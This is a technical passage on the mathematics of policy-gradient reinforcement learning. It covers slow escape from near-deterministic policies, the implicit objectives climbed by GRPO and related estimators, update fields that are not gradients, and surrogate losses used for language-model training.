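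Once the policy is there, the worst arm keeps it in place. Suppose the probabilities have become 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05. The average payout is 0.861, which is below the middle arm's 0.9 only because the policy still sometimes pulls the worst arm. The middle arm therefore still has a positive advantage, and its parameter rises 26 times as fast as the best arm's. The best arm's probability falls, even though J rises the whole time. The middle arm's advantage turns negative only when the worst arm's probability is nearly zero, and then the policy faces the same wait as in the two-armed case, with a tiny p and Δ = 0.1. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) calls this mechanism self-trapping. Sampling noise can trap a policy permanently, but there is no noise here and the policy always escapes.

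In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact gradient ascent on a softmax policy escapes these flat regions and converges to the optimal policy if the step size is small enough, each action in each state has its own parameter, and every state has a positive probability of being the start state. This is not obvious, because J is not concave and its slope also goes to zero near every bad deterministic policy. Their proof gave no rate of convergence. Mei and colleagues (2020) gave one for bandits, showing that after t steps the shortfall is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best arm at any point in the run. The bound is useful from a uniform start, where c is at least one over the number of arms. If c is 0.001, the bound is uninformative for the first million steps.

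One remedy for flat regions changes the objective function. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, gives the two-armed bandit the slope p(1 − p)(0.3 − τθ), where τ is the bonus's weight. With τ = 0.1, the slope at p = 0.01 is about 2.5 times as steep as before, but the factor p(1 − p) remains, and the maximum moves to p = 0.95. Mei and colleagues prove that ascent on such an objective closes the gap to its own maximum exponentially fast, which plain ascent cannot do. The other remedy keeps J and changes the update. Mei and Osband weight each action's term by a factor that depends on the action's advantage times its surprisal, −log π(a), so that rare bad actions almost drop out. For the limiting version, which drops every action with a negative advantage, they bound the time to leave the neighbourhood of a bad arm by the logarithm of the starting odds. The proof requires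 separate parameters for each state. With shared parameters, they construct a case where the modified update stops at a policy that isn't optimal. In a test with a small neural network classifying handwritten digits, however, it recovered from bad starts faster than the plain gradient.

### Longer episodes

When an episode requires several correct decisions, their probabilities multiply. In the two-step chain, J = σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂). If the policy takes action 1 with probability 0.01 in both states, the slope for each parameter is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0001. From there, exact gradient ascent with small steps needs about 5,200 units of time (step size times number of steps) to bring both probabilities to 0.5, compared with 108 for a single decision.

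Agarwal and colleagues proved a strong version of this for a long chain with four actions per state, where only one action leads towards the reward. If the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 everywhere, the slope of J is at most (1/3)^(H/4), where H is roughly the length of the chain. For H = 1,000 that is about 10⁻¹¹⁹, too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent. The parameters here are already the action probabilities, so the change of coordinates that worked for the bandit doesn't help. Algorithms that explore systematically can solve the same chain with a number of samples polynomial in H, so the difficulty comes from following the slope.

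The convergence theorem doesn't cover chains of this kind, because their episodes all start in one state. It doesn't cover language models either, because their episodes start at a prompt and never in the middle of a response. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether ascent still converges without the condition on start states, and Mei and colleagues gave an example where it doesn't. In their example, each state leads only to itself, and the start distribution leaves one state out. The slope is zero for that state's parameters, so the policy there never improves. This doesn't affect J, because no episode visits that state. In the two-step chain, by contrast, J slopes upwards everywhere, and exact ascent eventually converges to the maximum.

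The end can be very far away. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a problem that meets the theorem's conditions, with at most three actions per state, a uniform policy at the start and a uniform distribution over start states. Exact ascent on it needs at least

(c₁/η) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

iterations to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. Here |S| is the number of states, η the step size, γ the discount factor, and c₁ and c₂ are constants.

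The construction is a chain in which the best action at each state pays off only if the policy already acts well at earlier states. Until it does, a mediocre action with an immediate reward looks better, and gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of the best one. By the time the policy acts well at the earlier states, that probability is tiny and the policy has to climb out of a flat region. The number of steps each state takes is at least about the number taken two states earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the state two places further along takes at least 32,000, the one four places along 5.6 million and the one six places along 13 billion.

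Li and colleagues designed this example as a worst case, and their theorem applies only when the number of states exceeds a constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶, a term that reaches 244 million at γ = 0.96. The theorem still shows that the plain gradient has no general guarantee of reasonable speed, even when gradients are exact. The natural gradient does have one in that setting, and the number of iterations it needs doesn't depend on the number of states. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes the plain gradient's failure to the same factor as in the bandit, which is that progress stalls when the probability of the optimal action is close to zero.

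### Several tasks in one network

Shared weights can push a policy into the flat regions. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues studied this in *Ray Interference* (2019), using an example small enough to solve exactly. There are two situations and two actions, and each situation has a different correct action with a reward of 1. The policy has one parameter for each situation and a third that shifts it towards action 1 in both. Changing the third parameter raises the success probability in one situation and lowers it in the other. The gradients of these two probabilities, J₁ and J₂, therefore partly oppose each other, and the cosine of the angle between them is −1/2 at every θ.

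Under exact ascent on J₁ + J₂, the first success probability changes at the rate

dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁) J₂(1 − J₂)

and the second by the same formula with the labels swapped. At J₁ = 0.5 and J₂ = 0.1, the first rises at 0.10 and the second falls at 0.006. Schaul and colleagues call such a region winner-take-all. A more lopsided start does more damage. From J₁ = 0.5 and J₂ = 0.02, the second falls to about 0.003 while the first climbs above 0.99. The wait for the second grows like one over its probability, so learning the first task has made learning the other take several times longer. Meanwhile the total sits just below 1, on a plateau.

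The plateaus lie near the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), where performance is perfect on one task and zero on the other, and the slope is zero. These are saddle points, because the total still rises in the direction of the unlearned task. Schaul and colleagues estimated that runs starting from low performance are more likely than not to begin in a winner-take-all region. In their simulations, about 20% of such runs crossed a plateau where progress slowed to a rate of 10⁻⁵ or less. With eight situations and eight actions, the runs typically learned about three tasks and then the rest one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the last.

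They then removed the two ingredients separately. Using a separate network for each task removed the interference, and the very flat plateaus disappeared. Supervised training kept the interference at −1/2, but the plateaus still disappeared, leaving the optimum as the only fixed point. In their summary, learning speed is u(1 − u) for REINFORCE and 1 − u for supervised learning, where u is current success. They attribute the extra factor of u to on-policy data.

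Letting the policy act at random 10% of the time also helped, which surprised some of the researchers. With two actions, the speed becomes (0.9u + 0.05)(1 − u), which is 0.05 at u = 0 instead of zero. This works because the learner doesn't correct for the random actions, so its average update is no longer the gradient of J. If it reweighted its updates to restore that gradient, the factor u(1 − u) would return.

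It is less clear how much this happens in large networks. Schaul and colleagues hypothesize that it may explain plateaus in Atari games such as Ms. Pac-Man, where learning to pick up pellets and learning to avoid ghosts could interfere with each other. They also point out that many complex tasks show no plateaus, and that learning one skill can help with learning another.

### Cliffs

A fixed function can also be too steep for gradient methods to follow. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) studies control problems with continuous states, no fixed end and discounted costs. In a chaotic system, two trajectories that start almost together separate exponentially, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent, λ. Discounting shrinks the effect of later differences by a factor γ at each step. If λ is greater than −log γ, the differences grow faster than discounting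 shrinks them, and J may have no gradient.

A small change to one of their examples shows how J can become arbitrarily steep. The state s is a number between −1 and 1 and starts at 0. At each step the policy picks the action 2s + θ, clipped to between −1 and 1, which becomes the next state. The reward is minus the distance of the state from 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. At θ = 0 the state never moves, so J = 0. At θ = 10⁻⁶ the state roughly doubles each step and reaches 1 after 20 steps, which gives J = −1.4. At θ = 10⁻¹² it takes 40 steps, and J = −0.17. Making θ a million times smaller brings J only about eight times closer to 0, so the slope of J grows without limit as θ approaches 0. J still has a fixed value at each θ, and every evaluation at θ = 10⁻⁶ gives −1.4.

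This example has one such point, but Wang and colleagues study landscapes that are rough at every scale over whole regions, where no small step reliably reduces cost. Their theorem for deterministic policies guarantees only a weak form of continuity when λ exceeds −log γ, which allows a fractal landscape but doesn't prove that any particular task has one. They argue that some of the fluctuation in learning curves comes from the landscape, and propose a way to test for roughness from samples.

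If a language model has a maximum response length, J has no true cliffs, because it is a finite sum of differentiable probabilities. The gradient therefore always exists, but it can be huge. If the example stops after 40 steps, the slope just to the right of θ = 0 is about −20 billion. The general guarantee for problems with finitely many states is also loose. For rewards between 0 and 1, Mei and colleagues bound the curvature of J by 8/(1 − γ)³, which is 8 million at γ = 0.99.

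### Prompts the model almost never solves

Davis and Recht's condition that the starting model must sometimes answer correctly also applies to exact gradients. Agarwal and colleagues note that a policy that never reaches a reward has a gradient of exactly zero, however far it is from the best policy. A softmax gives every response some probability, so a language model's gradient is never exactly zero. But if the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, exact gradient ascent needs about a million units of training time to make the correct answer common.

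Maximising log p instead would cancel the factor p and make the slope nearly 1. But the learner would need a million attempts on average to find a correct response, and it couldn't estimate the slope until it found one. Changing the objective therefore reduces the number of gradient steps but not the number of attempts needed to find a correct response. If a person wrote out a solution, the learner wouldn't have to search for one, but that would be supervised learning.

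Ge and colleagues give the corresponding bound for a simplified language model whose policy is a softmax of fixed features and whose prompts each have one correct answer. The exact gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times p(1 − p), so prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves contribute little. In their experiments, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which partly cancels this factor, helped most on the harder prompts. The gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal for much of training and overlapped more late on. A single step on an easy prompt therefore did little for a hard one, though small effects in the same direction could still add up over thousands of steps.

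## Updates that follow a different function, or none

A learner with exact gradients climbs J, but most algorithms in use do not follow the gradient of J, even on average. They divide rewards by a standard deviation, skip prompts that the model nearly always solves or fails, or leave out a discount factor. If the average update at θ depends only on θ, it defines an update field, which assigns a vector to each point of parameter space. This field may be the gradient of some function other than J, in which case training climbs that fixed function even though nobody specified it. Other update fields are not the gradient of any function.

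### Testing for a hidden objective

With one parameter, the updates are always the slopes of some function, namely their integral. With two or more, such a function may not exist. If the update F = (F₁, F₂) is the gradient of a smooth function f, then ∂F₁/∂θ₂ and ∂F₂/∂θ₁ are both second derivatives of f with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, taken in different orders, so they must be equal. With more parameters, the matrix of derivatives ∂Fᵢ/∂θⱼ must be symmetric. If F is smooth on all of parameter space, symmetry everywhere also guarantees that f exists.

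An equivalent test is to move from one point to another in small steps, multiply the length of each step by the component of the arrow along that step, and add up the results. For a gradient field, the sum is f at the end minus f at the start, whatever the route.

In the two-step chain, J = σ₁σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the probabilities of taking action 1 in states 1 and 2. If both start at 0.2, raising σ₁ to 0.8 increases J by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and then raising σ₂ to 0.8 adds 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Raising σ₂ first gives the same two increases. In either order, J rises by 0.60, from 0.04 to 0.64.

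A field can fail this test just because the gradient has been rescaled. Lehmann noted that implementations commonly leave out the average episode length, which is 1 + σ₁ in the chain. Dividing the gradient by 1 + σ₁ gives a field whose gain is 0.35 if σ₁ changes first and 0.42 if σ₂ does, so it is not the gradient of any function. The field still points along ∇J everywhere, so only the speed of ascent changes. Williams's separate positive step sizes for each weight also usually produce a field that fails the test, though the updates still go uphill on J.

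So it matters more whether some function rises whenever the learner follows the update directions. A positive rescaling of a gradient passes this weaker test, but a field that circulates fails it, because following the field leads back to the starting point, where any function has its original value again.

### Functions of the success probability

For a language model with rewards of 1 and 0, the function that the updates follow, if any, can be determined exactly for a large family of algorithms. Davis and Recht consider algorithms that sample M responses to a prompt and multiply the score vector of each response by a weight. The weight is b_s for a correct response and a_s for a wrong one, where s is the number of correct responses among the other M − 1.

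Write p for the prompt's success probability. The average of reward times score is ∇p, by the log-derivative trick. The average score over all responses is zero, so the wrong responses contribute −∇p. The other responses are independent of this one, which means that for a given s the average weighted score is

b_s ∇p − a_s ∇p = (b_s − a_s) ∇p

Now average over s, which is the number of successes in M − 1 independent tries:

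κ(p) = Σ_s (b_s − a_s) · C(M−1, s) · p^s (1 − p)^(M−1−s)

Here C(M−1, s) counts the ways to choose which s of the others are correct. The average update is κ(p)∇p. The factor κ depends on the parameters only through p, so it has an antiderivative h with h′ = κ, and by the chain rule κ(p)∇p = ∇h(p). Averaged over prompts, the algorithm climbs

J_h(θ) = E_x[ h(p_θ(x)) ]

The choice of weights, which designers usually justify as a way to reduce variance, has also chosen the function.

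With eight responses, REINFORCE uses b_s = 1 and a_s = 0, so κ = 1 and h(p) = p. The leave-one-out weights are 1 − s/7 and −s/7, which also differ by 1, so h is the same. Subtracting the average of all eight rewards shortens the gradient slightly and gives h(p) = 7p/8.

Rejection sampling in this setting means averaging the scores of the correct responses only and skipping the prompt if there are none. With three correct out of eight, each gets a weight of 8/3 before the division by eight. The sum then works out to

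κ(p) = (1 − (1 − p)^M) / p

When the batch is likely to contain a correct answer, the numerator is near 1, so κ is near 1/p, the derivative of log p. As correct answers become rarer, κ levels off at the batch size M. With eight samples and p = 0.01, κ is 7.7, whereas the slope of log p is 100. Davis and Recht follow the logarithm exactly by having the learner sample until it has a fixed number of correct responses, which takes an average of 1/p samples per correct response.

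With three correct answers out of eight, GRPO's division by the batch standard deviation gives correct answers a weight of 1.29 and wrong ones −0.77. With many samples, the standard deviation approaches √(p(1 − p)), so κ approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), the derivative of 2 arcsin√p. Small batches flatten this curve. With eight samples, κ is about 2.6 at p = 0.01, compared with 10 in the limit. Implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant brings h closer to the identity.

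Thrampoulidis and colleagues made the same translation for more algorithms, in the limit of many samples. They also studied methods for increasing Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table combines their results with those of Davis and Recht. Its last two columns give the average of h for two models on two prompts. The first model succeeds half the time on both prompts, and the second succeeds 90% of the time on one prompt and 15% on the other.

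| Method | Factor on ∇p | Function h(p) | Rates 0.5 and 0.5 | Rates 0.9 and 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, leave-one-out | 1 | p | 0.50 | **0.53** |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 2 arcsin√p | 1.57 | **1.65** |
| GRPO, dividing by the variance | 1/(p(1−p)) | log(p/(1−p)) | 0.00 | **0.23** |
| Rejection sampling | 1/p | log p | **−0.69** | −1.00 |
| GRPO times the failure rate | √((1−p)/p) | arcsin√p + √(p(1−p)) | **1.29** | 1.15 |
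| Leave-one-out for Pass@2 | 2(1−p) | 1 − (1−p)² | **0.75** | 0.63 |
| GRPO shaped for Pass@2 | 1/√(1−(1−p)²) | arcsin√(1−(1−p)²) | **1.05** | 1.01 |

The mean and GRPO's function are higher for the lopsided model, while the logarithm is higher for the even one, because the logarithm falls more from 0.5 to 0.15 than it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Every function in the table increases with p, so on a single prompt they all rank models the same way. They are also all highest for a model that solves every prompt every time. Their rankings differ only when a model has to lose some success on one prompt to gain it on another, which is common when prompts share weights.

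GRPO's factor is the same at p and at 1 − p, so it amplifies nearly solved prompts as much as nearly hopeless ones. Suppose an update lowers the success rate on one prompt from 0.50 to 0.47 and raises it on another from 0.98 to 0.99. The mean success rate falls, but GRPO's function rises. Multiplying by the failure rate, a common way to favour hard prompts, removes the extra weight on nearly solved ones. Thrampoulidis and colleagues read the term this adds, √(p(1 − p)), as a regulariser, since it rewards the model for leaving some probability on wrong answers, which keeps it exploring.

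Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h over the identity. They compare the choice to that between log loss and hinge loss, two standard losses that give similar classifiers when data are plentiful. The comparison seems right for a large model trained for long enough. It is less reassuring for a run that stops early, when the average reward can fall even though the algorithm follows its weights exactly. All of this also assumes one unclipped update per batch.

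### Letting the learner pick its prompts

The derivation needs less than it used. Suppose a rule sets the weights from the pattern of right and wrong answers to a prompt, in any way at all. Given the pattern, the average score of a correct response is ∇p/p and that of a wrong one is −∇p/(1 − p). The average update is then some function of p times ∇p, and a continuous function of one variable always has an antiderivative. Thrampoulidis and colleagues state this in the limit of many samples. If the average scores of the correct and wrong responses get the weights ω₊(p) and −ω₋(p), then

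h′(p) = ω₊(p)/p + ω₋(p)/(1 − p)

A rule may therefore even use the learner's own results to decide whether to train on a prompt.

In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) do this to save computing time. They gave 1,000 maths prompts to two models and sampled 50 responses to each. The smaller model failed all 50 attempts on 34% of the prompts, and the larger one did so on 25.8%. Sampling responses to such prompts takes as much computing time as for any others, but the model learns almost nothing from them. Their method first draws four to eight responses to a prompt and drops the prompt if all are right or all are wrong. It then draws more responses to each remaining prompt, for a total of 24. In their experiments, most runs reached a given accuracy two to six times faster.

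The set of training prompts now changes with the model. A prompt the model currently fails may enter later and leave once the model has mastered it. But whether a prompt survives depends only on the answers to that prompt, so the argument still applies. With leave-one-out weights, eight screening responses and 16 further responses, the factor on ∇p is 0.99 at p = 0.5 and 0.38 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. The filter flattens the function near p = 0 and p = 1 but leaves it increasing. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method implicitly optimises the average over prompts of an increasing function of p. Their preprint has carried a notice since 5 September 2025 that it contains an issue under investigation and that results may change, so the speed-ups in particular are provisional.

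The claim is slightly too strong because the learner keeps drawing prompts until it has a full batch of survivors. This divides the average update by the overall survival rate, which depends on the success rates of all prompts, so the field usually fails the symmetry test. But the divisor is positive and the same for every prompt, so dividing by it again changes only the speed.

When a prompt's weight depends on success on other prompts, the update may not be the gradient of any function. Suppose a curriculum weights prompt 2 by the model's success rate on prompt 1, so the update is ∇p₁ + p₁∇p₂. Raising both rates from 0.2 to 0.8 gains 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.08 if prompt 1 rises first, but 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.72 if prompt 2 does. A gradient would give the same total in either order, so this update isn't one. It is a rescaled gradient, though, because dividing it by p₁ gives ∇p₁/p₁ + ∇p₂, the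 gradient of log p₁ + p₂. Such a divisor always exists, at least locally, for two prompts with positive weights, but often not for three. If each prompt's weight is the success rate on the one before it, in a ring, no divisor makes the update a gradient, and no function of the three rates determines which trade-offs between prompts the rule will accept.

An update can also depend on something other than θ. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning*, compare the average reward of each new batch with that of the last several batches. The learner repeats the previous update in proportion to any gain and partly reverses it after a drop. In the example of two bandit runs that meet at θ = 0, the policy's average reward there is 0.85. The run climbing to that point has recent averages below 0.85 and repeats its last step, while the run falling to it has recent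 averages above 0.85 and partly reverses its last step. The same parameters get different average updates, so this algorithm has no update field over θ to test. The algorithm does not change the function J, and Wang and colleagues point out that the step-to-step improvements add up to the final J minus the initial J.

### The discount factor that practical code omits

Discounting brings in a field that is no gradient by a more ordinary route. For the discounted objective, the policy gradient theorem multiplies the action values of step t by γᵗ:

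∇J_γ = E[ Σ_t γᵗ Q_γ(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The action values Q_γ already discount the rewards that follow an action. The outer factor γᵗ also shrinks the update terms for actions late in the episode. Practical code usually keeps the discount inside Q_γ and drops the outer one. With γ = 0.99, the outer factor at step 500 is below 0.01, so an update that kept it would do little to improve late behaviour.

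Nota and Thomas asked in 2020 whether the update without the outer factor is the gradient of anything. They revised the paper in October 2026, correcting some of the mathematical statements and keeping the main result, which is that in general it is not. Their proof is the two-step chain. Dropping the outer factor gives the field

F₁ = γ σ₁(1 − σ₁) σ₂ and F₂ = σ₁ σ₂(1 − σ₂)

F₁ has a factor of γ because the reward comes one step after the decision in state 1. F₂ has none because the reward comes immediately after the decision in state 2, and the code doesn't discount for the step taken to reach that state. The cross derivatives ∂F₂/∂θ₁ and ∂F₁/∂θ₂ differ by (1 − γ)σ₁(1 − σ₁)σ₂(1 − σ₂), which is positive for every θ when γ < 1.

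The routes show the same gap:

| γ | Order | First leg | Second leg | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | State 1, then state 2 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | State 2, then state 1 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 1 | State 1, then state 2 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 1 | State 2, then state 1 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

With γ = 0.5, going up by one route and back down by the other returns the policy to its starting point with an accumulated gain of 0.18, whereas any function of θ would show no net change.

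Nota and Thomas also show where the asymmetry comes from. They rewrite the field as

F = Σ_s d(s) ∇V_γ(s)

where V_γ(s) is the discounted value of state s and d(s) is the probability of starting there plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits. The update improves the value of each state in proportion to how much the current policy visits it, as if those visits were fixed. They depend on θ, and the update leaves out ∇d, much as retraining in performative prediction does.

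The omission is harmless in the chain itself. F₁ is γ times the slope of the undiscounted return σ₁σ₂ with respect to θ₁, and F₂ is its slope with respect to θ₂, so the field always points uphill on that return, with a smaller step size for θ₁.

In another of their examples, every episode passes through two decisions, and a single parameter sets the probability p of action 1 in both. At the first decision, the reward is 1 for action 1 and −1 for action 2. At the second, action 1 gives a reward of −2 and then 100, while action 2 gives 2 and then −100. Always taking action 1 earns 99 in total, and always taking action 2 earns −99. With γ = 0, only immediate rewards count, so the discounted objective includes only the first reward and equals 2p − 1. Like the expected total reward, it is highest at p = 1.

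The practical update credits each decision with its immediate reward. The first contributes 2p(1 − p) and the second −4p(1 − p), so the total is −2p(1 − p), which is negative at every θ. Exact updates with step sizes that sum to infinity therefore push p towards 0. That is the worst policy under either objective, with returns of −1 and −99. Any field with one parameter passes the symmetry test, so this update is still the gradient of a fixed function, −2p.

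Setting γ = 0 keeps the arithmetic short, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples are possible with γ at 0.99 or higher when episodes are long. In this example, γ = 0.99 would have the same effect if 500 uneventful steps separated each reward from the next. The shared parameter also matters, and neural networks normally share parameters.

Undiscounted training avoids this problem because, with γ = 1, the outer factor is 1 at every step and omitting it changes nothing. The field is then the true gradient of the undiscounted return. The same holds for episodes of one step. This error therefore doesn't arise when a language model is trained on a single undiscounted reward at the end of each response, whatever else its update does.

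Algorithms for game playing and robot control almost always omit the outer factor. Nota and Thomas found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular code library, stable-baselines, drop it, and that only one of the eight papers says so. Two of the papers state a gradient formula that is false as written. The theorem covers only exact, on-policy updates without natural-gradient scaling, stored experience or entropy bonuses, so it doesn't apply to all eight algorithms as they run. Nota and Thomas leave open why methods without the factor work as well as they do. Part of the answer may be that, as in the chain, following a field that isn't a gradient can still increase the return people care about.

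### Rewards that depend on the other samples

GRPO's implied function rests on the assumption that a response's reward depends only on that response. Developers who want varied answers often break this assumption on purpose by adding a bonus for differing from the other responses to the same prompt, or a penalty for repeating them. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) worked out what the usual estimators do in this case.

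Suppose a policy samples K independent responses to one prompt, and each response's reward may depend on the other responses but not on their order. Let J be the expected average reward of the group. J is still a fixed function of θ, because θ determines the probability of each group. Let own(y) be the expected reward of a response y, and let ext(y) be the expected total reward of the other K − 1 responses when y is in the group. If each reward depends only on the response being scored, ext(y) is the same for every y.

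Changing the policy changes every response, and every response affects all K rewards, so the true gradient counts both parts in full:

∇J = E[ (own(y) + ext(y)) ∇log π_θ(y) ]

REINFORCE without a baseline credits a response with its own reward only, which gives ext a weight of 0. The leave-one-out baseline was harmless when a response had no influence on its groupmates' rewards. Now it has, and the subtracted average carries ext(y)/(K − 1) with it. The expected update becomes, up to a constant factor,

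E[ (own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1)) ∇log π_θ(y) ]

GRPO's group average differs only by a constant factor, so it has the same effect. A response gets less credit when it raises the rewards of the other responses in its group, and more when it lowers them.

Suppose GRPO samples two responses, both with quality 0.8, and the reward multiplies quality by 1 + 2d, where d is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they are the same. Two different answers earn 2.4 each and two identical ones earn 0.8 each. GRPO subtracts the average within the pair, which leaves zero in both cases, so the bonus has no effect on the update, however large it is. With K responses per group, GRPO keeps a fraction (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of the true weight of a bonus that both members of a pair share equally. This fraction is 0 at K = 2, 1/3 at K = 4 and 3/7 at K = 8, and it stays below one half for every K.

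GRPO still climbs a function when the bonus is symmetric in this way. If the reward is a quality f plus λ times the share of groupmates with a different answer, the true objective is the average quality plus λ(1 − Σπ²), where Σπ² is the chance that two samples agree. GRPO climbs the same expression with the second term shrunk by the fraction above. Gao and colleagues could therefore calculate where training should end, and they tested their predictions on the language model Qwen3.5-9B. The model answered four-option prompts with a single letter, so they could read its probabilities directly. The options had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and training ran for 500 steps on 128 prompts. They also trained with a corrected estimator, Team-GRPO, which recomputes the group's rewards without each response and credits the response with the change it makes to the average reward. This restores the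 weight of +1 on ext.

| Estimator, with λ = 1 | K | Predicted probabilities | Probabilities after training | J at the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 4 | 0.875, 0.125, 0, 0 | 0.878, 0.122, 0, 0 | 1.16 |
| GRPO | 8 | 0.792, 0.208, 0, 0 | 0.797, 0.203, 0, 0 | 1.23 |
| REINFORCE | 2 | 0.750, 0.250, 0, 0 | 0.758, 0.242, 0, 0 | 1.25 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 0.537, 0.287, 0.138, 0.037 | 0.541, 0.285, 0.136, 0.038 | 1.32 |

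In each of the 12 runs whose end point has a formula, the absolute errors in the four probabilities added up to at most 0.018. A policy that picks letters at random scores 1.175 on J, so GRPO with groups of K = 2 or K = 4 made the model worse on J, the objective its designers had set. Tripling λ fixes the problem for K = 4, as expected from the fraction 1/3, but nothing fixes it for K = 2.

The larger experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions and answers from many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the target t was that country's distribution of answers. Each response's reward was twice the target share of its answer, minus the fraction of the other responses in its group that gave the same answer. The group's average reward is then highest exactly when the model's distribution π equals t. For a target of 45%, 30%,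 15% and 10%, GRPO's fixed point puts 100% on the most common answer at K = 2, and 72.5% and 27.5% on the top two at K = 4, so the two least common answers disappear in both cases.

Gao and colleagues trained on 32,372 question-country pairs for 200 steps, with 256 responses per step, and tested on 510 questions the model had not seen. They measured the squared distance between π and t, which was 0.197 before training.

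| Estimator | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| REINFORCE | 0.131 | same average update | same average update |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, GRPO left the model two and a half times as far from human opinion as it was before training. On about 97% of the test items, at least nine in ten of its samples gave the same answer. Larger groups stopped the collapse but left most of the error. Across 13 configurations, the predicted and measured concentrations of the trained policies had a correlation of 0.995. The evidence comes from one model family, and the researchers who measured the failure also propose the remedy. However, they fixed their predictions before the runs, and the prediction errors are small. Adding GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, which they left out of the main runs, changed little.

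In all these cases GRPO climbs a fixed function, but the wrong one. When the two members of a pair can receive different rewards, it may not be climbing any function. Suppose response y earns M(y, y′) from a groupmate y′. Split M into a symmetric part S, which both members receive alike, and an antisymmetric part A, which one gains at the other's expense. These transfers cancel in the group's total reward, so the true gradient contains only S, but GRPO keeps A with weight K/(K − 1). In terms of the answer probabilities, A adds an antisymmetric part to the derivative matrix, so the symmetry test fails unless A is just the difference between the two answers' quality scores.

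The update is pure circulation if a judge compares answers in pairs, gives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and prefers answer a to b, b to c and c to a. The rewards in a group always add up to zero, so J is zero for every policy and its gradient vanishes. GRPO still moves the policy, as self-play does in rock-paper-scissors. With exact updates and very small steps, the policy circles the even mixture of a, b and c and returns to where it started.

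Rewards used in practice mix the two parts. A common design multiplies a response's quality by its average distance from its groupmates. The better answer then gains more from the same distance, so A keeps a share that adjusting λ cannot remove. Gao and colleagues trained the same 9B model with this reward on open-ended prompts and scored sets of ten samples on a benchmark called NoveltyBench. With K = 2, GRPO lowered the average number of distinct answers from 4.33 to 2.65 and the overall usefulness of the set from 4.01 to 3.44. Team-GRPO raised them to 4.56 and 4.61, respectively. GRPO's runs settled on a few good answers rather than cycling. The quality of a single sample rose from 7.58 to 9.04, so the training would have looked successful to anyone evaluating one response at a time.

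## Surrogate objectives that are rebuilt at every step

The training code contains a batch loss, which OpenAI's course advises ignoring, rather than J itself. A software library differentiates this loss with the batch held fixed, and after one or several updates the program builds a new loss from fresh samples. The best parameters for one loss are usually not the best for the next, so training looks like the pursuit of a target that moves as the policy changes.

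### A new loss for every batch

In the bandit, the simplest loss multiplies the log-probability of each pull by its payout minus a baseline. (Code flips the sign, because optimisers minimise. Here higher is better.) Take the policy's average payout as the baseline and a batch large enough to ignore chance. If the old policy pulled arm 1 with probability p, the loss at a new parameter θ′ is

0.3p(1 − p) [log σ(θ′) − log(1 − σ(θ′))] = 0.3p(1 − p) θ′

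which is a straight line. Its slope is 0.075 for a batch from θ = 0 and 0.031 for a batch from θ = 2. These are the slopes of J at those two points, so each loss runs parallel to the tangent of J where the learner collected the batch.

Without a baseline, a batch from p = 0.5 gives the loss 0.5 log p′ + 0.35 log(1 − p′), which peaks at p′ = 0.59. If the learner moves there and samples again, the new loss peaks at 0.67, and the next one peaks at 0.74. Over these steps, J rises from 0.85 to 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92.

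*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training language models in almost this way. Responses earned a reward of 1 if they were correct and under a length limit, and 0 otherwise. Removing two other terms from GRPO left the ordinary supervised loss on the model's own successful responses. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average response shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy over five maths benchmarks went from 59.0% to 59.9%. The researchers attribute the result mainly to fresh on-policy data.

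### The performance-difference identity

To take several steps on one batch, a learner needs to know how J at new parameters relates to data from old ones. Sham Kakade and John Langford published an exact relation in 2002, and Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, built an algorithm on it. It uses the advantage A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s), which is how much better action a is than the old policy's average in state s. For an old policy π and any new policy π′,

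J(π′) = J(π) + E_π′[ Σ_t A_π(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The new policy's return is the old one's plus all the advantages that the new policy collects, as measured by the old policy's values.

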